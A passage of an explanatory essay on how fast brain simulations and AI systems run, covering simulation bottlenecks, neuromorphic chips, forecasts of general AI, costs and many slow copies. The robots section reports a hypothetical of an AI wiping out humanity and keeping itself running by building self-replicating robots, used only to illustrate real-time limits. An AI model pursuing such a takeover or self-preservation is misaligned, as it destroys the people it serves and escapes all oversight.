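| by 2019 | Human-sized cerebellum, 68 billion neurons | simple | K computer | 578 |
| by 2019 | Rat hippocampus, 800,000 neurons | about 700 compartments | 4,096 processor cores | 16,200 |
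| 2023 | Network the size of a human brain, 86 billion neurons | simple | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| 2025 | Small patch of mouse motor cortex, 10,073 neurons | over 700 compartments in one main type | 64-node supercomputer | about 7,200 |
| 2025 | Whole mouse cortex, almost 10 million neurons | hundreds of compartments | Fugaku | at most 32 |

The figures for the cerebellum and the 86-billion-neuron network come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The hippocampus time comes from *Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With the GENESIS Neuronal Simulator*, and the motor cortex time comes from *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex*.

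The mouse-cortex simulation used the full Fugaku supercomputer in Japan, which performs more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second. According to GeekWire, each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state, so it was not processing visual input, controlling movement or performing a task.

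A slowdown factor is hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the simulation is. The simulated patch of motor cortex had only about ten thousand neurons, but it ran at least sixty times slower than the 86-billion-neuron network. The computer's size also matters. At a similar level of detail, Fugaku simulated about a thousand times as many neurons as the motor-cortex study and ran more than two hundred times faster.

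The 86-billion-neuron network had about 550 synapses per neuron, while Carlsmith's figures imply 1,000 to 10,000 in a real brain. But its neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, far more often than Carlsmith thinks real neurons do on average. Fewer synapses make a simulation faster and more frequent firing makes it slower, so we can't tell from the factor of 65 how fast the same machine would run a realistic brain.

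When a simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, one day of brain activity takes more than two months to simulate, which is a serious obstacle to studying how a brain learns over days or weeks. For shorter experiments, researchers can work around the delay by running many simulations at once. The motor-cortex team ran more than 100,000 simulations. If each covered one second of brain activity, running them one after another would have taken about 23 years.

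### Why simulations fall behind the operation counts

The K computer could in theory perform 1.13 × 10^16 operations a second, according to *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest spiking neuron models need 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond. At 40, updating the cerebellum's 68 billion neurons for one second takes 2.7 × 10^15 operations, which the K computer could in theory do in a quarter of a second. The actual simulation took 578 seconds, so the machine clearly spent much of its time on something other than updating neurons. The calculation leaves out synapses, which usually need more operations than neurons.

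One cause of the delay is the small time step. Simulations typically update all their neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second. Each update depends on the one before, so extra processors can't work on later steps in advance. To run in real time, the machine has to finish each step within 0.1 milliseconds, including any communication between processors. If a step takes 6.5 milliseconds, the simulation runs 65 times slower than real time.

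Communication takes time because a neuron's pulse may have to reach thousands of others, many of them simulated on different processors. Early programs sent every pulse to every processor, which then checked whether any of its neurons had to receive it. According to R&D World, this check required one bit of memory on each processor for every neuron in the network. At the scale of a human brain, each processor would have needed 100 times as much memory as processors in supercomputers then had.

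Brain signals often take a millisecond or more to travel between neurons. A program can therefore collect the pulses from several time steps and send them together, as long as they arrive before the receiving neurons need them. This reduces the number of messages, but each exchange still has to wait for the slowest processor.

A simulation can be slow because the machine has too little memory or because fetching data from memory takes too long. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store every synapse's strength, so the program recreated the network's anatomy at every time step. Even when everything fits, the processors may have to wait for data, because a pulse affects synapses whose records are scattered through memory, and fetching each record takes far longer than the arithmetic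 done on it.

Faster chips alone will not solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, that makes arithmetic about 240 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and communication about 5 times faster. A simulation that spends most of its time moving data therefore gains much less from a new supercomputer than the machine's peak speed suggests. In 2009, Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* estimated that simulating a human-sized cortex in real time would take more than 10^18 operations a second. Supercomputers have since passed that speed, but none of the human-sized networks in the table ran in real time.

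A program can avoid much of the computation by updating a synapse only when a pulse arrives, instead of at every time step. Most synapses are quiet at any moment, so Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach could cut the number of operations by a factor of 100 or more. The saving is smaller if neurons fire often, because tracking the events also takes computation. The approach is also hard to apply to detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously between pulses.

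### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware addresses the delays directly by imitating how brains are organised. It typically has many small processors or artificial neurons with their own memory nearby, and most designs compute mainly when a pulse arrives.

In *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* (2014), Sharp, Petersen and Furber simulated the part of a rat's brain that handles signals from its whiskers. They used prototypes of SpiNNaker, a machine with a thousand low-power processors. The model had 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and ran in real time. The network simulated on the K computer had about 35,000 times as many neurons.

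Some neuromorphic machines run faster than real time. BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, uses small electrical circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's but change about a thousand times faster. The chip is fast because the circuits physically reproduce this behaviour instead of calculating each time step. But a single chip has only 512 neurons, and the circuit design fixes which kinds of neuron behaviour it can reproduce.

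Larger machines tend to have few connections per neuron. Intel's Hala Point, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. That is at least nine times fewer than Carlsmith's figures imply for a human brain. Neuromorphic machines also generally use simple neurons and leave out most of the chemical signals that change how whole regions of the brain behave. They are good evidence that hardware can remove much of the delay in running a simple network, but they have not yet run a faithful copy of a large brain at any speed.

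### Hardware for a human emulation

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. At the top of this range, a machine that performed 10^18 operations a second would run a trillion times slower than real time, so one simulated second would take more than 30,000 years.

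Zanichelli and colleagues considered a brain model of moderate detail, with five compartments per neuron and synapses whose strength changes briefly with use. They estimate that simulating a human brain this way would need a cluster about as powerful as xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, if communication within the cluster did not slow it down. They think real-time emulation may be possible in the not-too-distant future. But their model leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

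Missing data is currently a bigger obstacle than speed. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains some 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 that people had checked for errors. The 86-billion-neuron network was based on brain scans and statistical rules rather than a map like this, so its wiring did not match any real person's.

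The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard brain simulation is even when speed doesn't matter. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Some simulated worms now reproduce particular behaviours, but Carlsmith noted in 2020 that none behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* concludes that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

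### Copying a brain and doing its work

Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Simulating the simplest spiking neuron in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations a second, and a single-compartment model that tracks how electrically charged particles enter and leave the cell can take more than a million. Moravec knew that 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but his estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons together without representing each one.

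For some tasks, emulating a brain takes far more computing than doing the task directly. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head. An emulation that needs 10^15 operations for each second of brain activity would use 2 × 10^16 operations to get the answer, while a chip can do the multiplication in one. If the emulation ran a thousand times slower than the person, it would take more than five hours, on hardware that could do the multiplication directly in a tiny fraction of a second.

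The slowdown factors in the table therefore measure how slowly computers copy biology, and an AI system that works differently may be much faster on the same machine. They also don't support Dennett's bet that no electronic computer could match a person's quick responses, since a computer might do so without simulating neurons.

Language models already do some of the brain's work with much less computing than a brain simulation would need. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token needs about 10^13 operations a second to write 50 tokens a second, which is a hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But writing is only part of what a brain does, so 10^13 operations a second may not be enough for the rest.

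## How does tolerating slowness change forecasts of general AI?

Many people forecast general AI by taking an estimate of the brain's operations per second and predicting when a computer that fast will be affordable. In 1998 Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and expected home computers to perform 10^14 instructions a second, his figure for the brain, before 2030.

That figure assumes that the machine must keep pace with a person, since Moravec's calculation required it to process ten images a second, like the retina. A program that spent 100 seconds on each image would find the same edges with a thousandth of the computing power. More generally,

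speed needed = speed of the brain ÷ tolerated slowdown factor

If the speed that a given sum buys doubles every D years, a mind with slowdown factor S becomes affordable sooner than a full-speed one by

years gained = D × log₂(S)

The research group Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025 bought about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

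| Tolerated slowdown factor | Doublings saved | Years gained | Years gained across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 to 7.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 11 | 9 to 15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 14 to 23 |

Tolerating slowness brings forecasts forward by fewer years when hardware improves faster. Moravec thought computers were doubling in performance every year, so accepting a thousandfold slowdown would have brought the 1998 forecast forward by only ten years. Actual progress has also been uneven. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

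Seventeen years is less than the uncertainty about the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, spans 13 doublings, or about 23 years at the same rate.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, made one forecast for a mind running at human speed and another that allowed a slower one. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer of January 2023 could run a mind as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the program. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. If gaming cards improve as fast as AI chips, they will be about 54 times faster after ten years, and the lower speed makes the task five times easier. Together these changes relax the requirement about 270-fold,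 but they raised Byrnes's probability by only ten points, so most of his remaining doubt must concern something other than a few years of hardware progress. He thought the most likely way for him to be badly wrong was that researchers would miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with far more computing power.

The gaming card Byrnes had in mind already came close to Moravec's 10^14 in theory, seven years before Moravec's date, but the program still doesn't exist. Tolerating slowness only brings forward the date when the hardware is sufficient. Because a mind needs more than speed, even that date may move less than the table suggests.

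### A slow mind needs just as much memory

Moravec noticed that computers usually had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions they performed per second, so they could go through their whole memory in about a second. Customers kept the ratio near that level. The first Macintosh, with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast in 1984, but a later model with the same speed and four megabytes was "intolerably slow". By this rule, a computer with enough memory for a human mind would usually be fast enough to run it at human speed.

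The objection is stronger for AI chips, which have far less memory relative to their speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100 chips. Together those chips can perform about 10^18 operations a second, ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Someone who bought that many for their memory would have no reason to run the mind slowly.

However, a slow mind can use slower and cheaper memory. If a full-speed mind has to read its 100 terabytes once a second, a mind slowed by a factor of 1,000 needs to read only 100 gigabytes a second. Thirteen solid-state drives that each hold 8 terabytes and read 10 gigabytes a second could store the mind and read all of it in 800 seconds. This works if the program reads its memory in long stretches, because fetching small scattered pieces from a drive takes much longer.

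The mind may also need far less than 100 terabytes. Byrnes guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which two H100s could hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

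Jacob Cannell, who has written about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, objected that memories compressed so tightly would take much more computation to use. A slow mind could accept the extra computation in exchange for needing less memory. Izhikevich's brain simulation made a similar trade by recreating its network's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it.

Tolerating slowness reduces the hardware needed only up to a point. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a human-speed mind for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes replied that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes, which is probably too little to hold the knowledge for human-level work, and that the chip is probably too slow to work out the missing knowledge on demand.

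### Training and experiments

A mind has to be developed before it can be run, even slowly. Byrnes compares two estimates of how much computing development takes relative to running the mind for a year. Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer uses about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put the ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models.

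If Karnofsky's figure is right, a computer that can train the mind in a year can afterwards run several hundred million copies at human speed. There would then be plenty of hardware to run the mind as soon as it was trained, and accepting slow copies would not make it arrive sooner. If training takes only as much computation as running the mind at human speed for 20 years, it needs much less hardware. But a mind that learns from one life at a slowdown factor of 1,000 would take 20,000 years to become an engineer, unless many copies shared the learning.

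Developers could also train a model slowly, but for no more than about two and a half years. That limit comes from Gottbrath and colleagues' rule for when to wait for a faster machine, with a doubling time of 1.7 years. A training run that needs three months on a large computer could therefore take about ten times as long on a smaller one. Developers could afford the smaller computer 5.6 years sooner, but the run would take 2.2 years longer, so the model would arrive about 3.4 years sooner.

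A finished program can run on weaker machines than those used to develop it. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots.

Slow hardware also delays the research that leads to a successful program. Moravec argued that this had held back AI for thirty years. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. Funding had fallen, so laboratories that once used multimillion-dollar machines ended up with $10,000 workstations of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

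John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposite view. In *What is artificial intelligence?* he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec thought this attitude was a minor reason researchers had not tried harder to get faster machines.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's evidence in a published exchange. He asked why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest, if the speed of each researcher's computer determines progress. Moravec replied that giving 1% of the laboratories everyone's equipment would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson also pointed out that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen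 fields that they thought depended on knowledge. A link between speed and progress in vision or chess might therefore not hold for AI as a whole.

In 1996, a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a computer that performed 50 million instructions a second. On the machines of the previous three decades, the same run would have taken nearly five years. McCarthy could say that those machines were fast enough for the proof, but most programs fail, and a researcher who has to wait five years for each result can try only a handful in a career.

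Modern AI gives Moravec more support. Training a recent large model requires roughly 10^26 operations, which would take about three trillion years at a million operations a second. A better program might need far less training, so McCarthy could still be right, but researchers found the methods that work today by using fast hardware.

Testing ideas on small models only partly makes up for slow computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little or even do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. In an invented example, a design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A laboratory with slow computers might test such a design in a small run, see almost no benefit and drop it.

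### Robots and physical work

A slow mind can write a proof but cannot carry a tray through a crowd, because that requires reacting in real time. Byrnes gave an example of how this limit affects forecasts when he asked whether an AI could keep itself running after wiping out humanity. It might begin with one server, a solar cell and one remotely controlled robot. The robot builds a second from old car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. But Byrnes wrote that the story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end graphics chips to run in real time. The 10,000 figure was hypothetical, and his own estimate was closer to one chip.

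If the robots ran 1,000 times slower than humans, each would need only ten chips, but eight hours of work would take eleven months. If they needed a month to double their number at human speed, the first doubling would take 83 years at the slower speed. The solar cell would probably wear out before then, because rust and decay would not slow down with the robots.

Byrnes suggests a better way to use fewer chips: simple autopilots could handle ordinary movements, leaving only tricky decisions to the mind. If each robot needed the mind 1% of the time, one mind could serve up to a hundred robots, and each robot would need only 100 chips on average. The robots would still work at normal speed as long as they did not all need help at once.

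Forecasters predicting when machines will be able to do research or write software can relax the real-time requirement for much of that work. They cannot relax it much for machines that can replace people in kitchens and factories, although the part that has to run in real time may be small.

### The cost of an hour's thought

Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than people, perhaps when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

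For a slow mind, the relevant price is

cost of an hour's thought = hourly cost of the machine × slowdown factor

In 2023 Byrnes noted that eight A100 chips rented for less than $10 an hour. If they could run a human-level mind at full speed, an hour of its thought would cost $10. If the mind ran 10 times slower, that hour of thought would cost $100, more than most people earn in an hour, and at 1,000 times slower it would cost $10,000.

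A smaller machine costs less per hour but takes proportionally longer, so the same amount of thinking costs the same. If running a mind at human speed costs $10,000 an hour, a machine a thousandth of the size costs $10 an hour but needs 1,000 hours to do an hour's worth of human-speed thinking, which still costs $10,000. Tolerating slowness therefore lowers the hourly cost of running a mind, which could bring the first demonstration forward by many years, but it hardly changes the date when machines become cheaper than people.

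Unlike an employee, a machine can work all 168 hours of the week, so with a slowdown factor of four it does about as much thinking as a person with a full-time job. The comparison with wages also matters less when nobody can do the work at any price, as with a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades.

The first machines worth their cost might be large and expensive. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) considers whether doubling the hardware could more than double the performance. If so, a machine that costs as much as a thousand people might do the work of a thousand people before any machine can match one person at one person's price. Small, slow machines would then give the least performance for the money. AI Impacts left open whether performance grows in this way.

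### How long would a slow system stay slow?

If a system becomes g times faster every year, it closes a gap of S in

years to close the gap = ln S ÷ ln g

Attempts to imitate the Super Nintendo, an old video game console, on other computers give an idea of how much speed better programs can add. According to an article that Byrnes cites, a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock ran 1,000 times faster than the console's. Less faithful imitations had run well in the 1990s on 25-megahertz computers, with clocks 120 times slower than the modern one. Some games needed special fixes but were still playable. A mind that first runs as a detailed copy of a brain might speed up in the same way once programmers learn which details they can leave out.

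In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into one scale of capability and compared models' positions on it with the computation used to train them. They estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since results for different families of models ranged from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year.

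At a sixfold improvement each year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 3.9 years. This is only an illustration, because Ho and colleagues measured how much computing it takes to train a model, not how quickly the model answers.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to running speed in *The Price of Progress*. They found the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition, they attributed about a factor of 3 to better algorithms.

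| What improves | Rate per year | Years to close a gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.5 | 5.6 | 11 | 17 |
| Algorithms for running a model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Price of a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Training computation for a given capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

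Gundlach and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the computing needed to run a model grows roughly as the square root of the computing used to train it. If training needs fall sixfold a year, running needs fall by a factor of about 2.4, which is close to the measured factor of 3. At a factor of 2.4 a year, a thousandfold gap takes almost eight years to close.

That applies to a mind that is slow because its owner has too little hardware. A mind that already has as many chips as it can use would speed up less. By Erdil's rule, a model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model that shrinks by a factor of 2.4 each year becomes only about 1.6 times as fast each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take some 15 years to close, unless chips or model designs also improved. These figures extend short trends a long way, but they show that the forecast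 depends heavily on why the mind is slow.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives another reason to expect help from software. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms were the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10^26 operations of training. A reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which agrees with Moravec's view that researchers need fast machines to find good programs.

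A gap can also reopen because the newest abilities often need more computing than earlier ones, even though last year's abilities quickly become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. Forecasters should therefore expect the most advanced systems to be slow or expensive, even while each particular ability gets faster.

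### Does AI become fast as soon as it succeeds?

Some people doubt that there will be a slow period at all. One commenter on Erdil's essay on clock speeds claimed that whenever people had got AI to do a task, it did it far faster than humans. Computers were faster at arithmetic when that was all they could do, and programs produce text and pictures much faster than writers and artists.

Another participant replied that chess programs in 1997, when run on ordinary computers, needed far more time than the top players to play equally well. The claim might also seem true only because of how people use the word "succeed". A much deeper search would have strengthened the Go programs that played like good amateurs, but nobody announced that computers had mastered the game slowly. People announced success only when a program beat the best players at normal speed.

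A third participant doubted that extra time would have helped so much. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people long stayed competitive with programs because they studied a few promising lines very deeply, while programs spread their effort over huge numbers of positions. A home computer of 1997 might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, which a long search would fill. But correspondence chess gives both sides more time, whereas a program is a slow equal of a human player if it matches the player when only the program gets extra time.

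This test is too easy to pass without a limit on the extra time. A program that tries every possible sequence of moves would play perfect Go, but it would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. It is more useful to ask how long a program remains between, say, 10 and 1,000 times slower than people. Closing that hundredfold gap takes 11 years at the rate of improvement in chips alone, and about four if algorithms improve threefold a year.

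Olympiad mathematics took less time. In one year, Google DeepMind went from proofs that took three days to working within the contest's time limit, though with a different system. The claim is false as a universal rule, but it is often nearly right about recent AI, where the slow period can be short enough that few people notice it.

### Many slow copies instead of one fast mind

An owner who cannot speed up a mind may still be able to run many copies of it. A thousand copies with a slowdown factor of 1,000 do as much thinking in total as one person. For a research project that has some steps that must follow one another and some that the copies can share,

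project time = slowdown factor × (serial part + shared part ÷ number of copies)

where both parts are the times that one person would take. Suppose a project would take a person ten years, and nine of them consist of work that the copies can share. A thousand copies at a tenth of human speed would finish in about ten years, no sooner than the single person. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, even a million copies would need 1,000 years, because that is how long the serial year takes. If only a hundredth of the project were serial, the thousand copies at a tenth of human speed would finish in 13 months.

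Copies do much better when research consists of trying many ideas. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of working and takes a week to test at human speed. In a hundred weeks, a person can test a hundred ideas and has a 63% chance of success. In the same time, a thousand copies, each with a slowdown factor of 100, can test one idea each, and at least one is almost certain to succeed. But the copies produce no results until the hundred weeks are over, and none can learn from another's failure.

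In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He arranged the program in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 million useful instructions a second, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk, because the processors kept waiting for data from one another. By contrast, he successfully ran learning programs on a few dozen ordinary machines at once, for weeks over the holidays. Copies of a mind differ from processors, but they would face the same delays if they depended on one another's results.

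Dozens of AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which shows that a large project can be divided among many AI workers. But each agent was fast, and the theorem already had a published proof that showed which pieces were needed. Nobody knows how much of a search for a new proof or a better AI design could be divided this way, so we can't safely assume that a thousand slow copies are equal to one fast researcher.

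### Minds that run at different speeds for different prices

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which emulated people, or ems, do most of the work. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, but others run more slowly, depending on what they do and who pays. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ems.

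An em that runs half as fast needs about half as much computing hardware but the same amount of memory, so

hourly cost = cost of memory + cost of computing at human speed ÷ slowdown factor

Suppose an em running at human speed costs $10 an hour for computing and one cent an hour for memory. Slowing it by a factor of 10 cuts the total from $10.01 to $1.01 an hour, and slowing it by a factor of 1,000 cuts the total to two cents. Slowing it further saves less than a cent an hour, because the memory cost stays the same. Hanson therefore expected the slowest ems to run at about the speed where memory and computing cost the same.

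Slowing an em down makes it cheaper to keep running but makes each thought more expensive. An hour of the em's experience costs $10.01 at human speed, $20 at a slowdown factor of 1,000, and about $10,000 at a factor of a million, nearly all of it for memory. Running very slowly therefore suits an em that mainly wants to go on existing, while one with work to do would get more thinking for the money at a higher speed.

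Hanson used the prices of memory and computing hardware to estimate that the slowest ems would run between a million and 100 trillion times slower than people, with a middle estimate of ten billion. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's memory and computing speed vary so much. An em running ten billion times slower than a person since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. If the em economy lasted a thousand years, that em would experience it as about three seconds.
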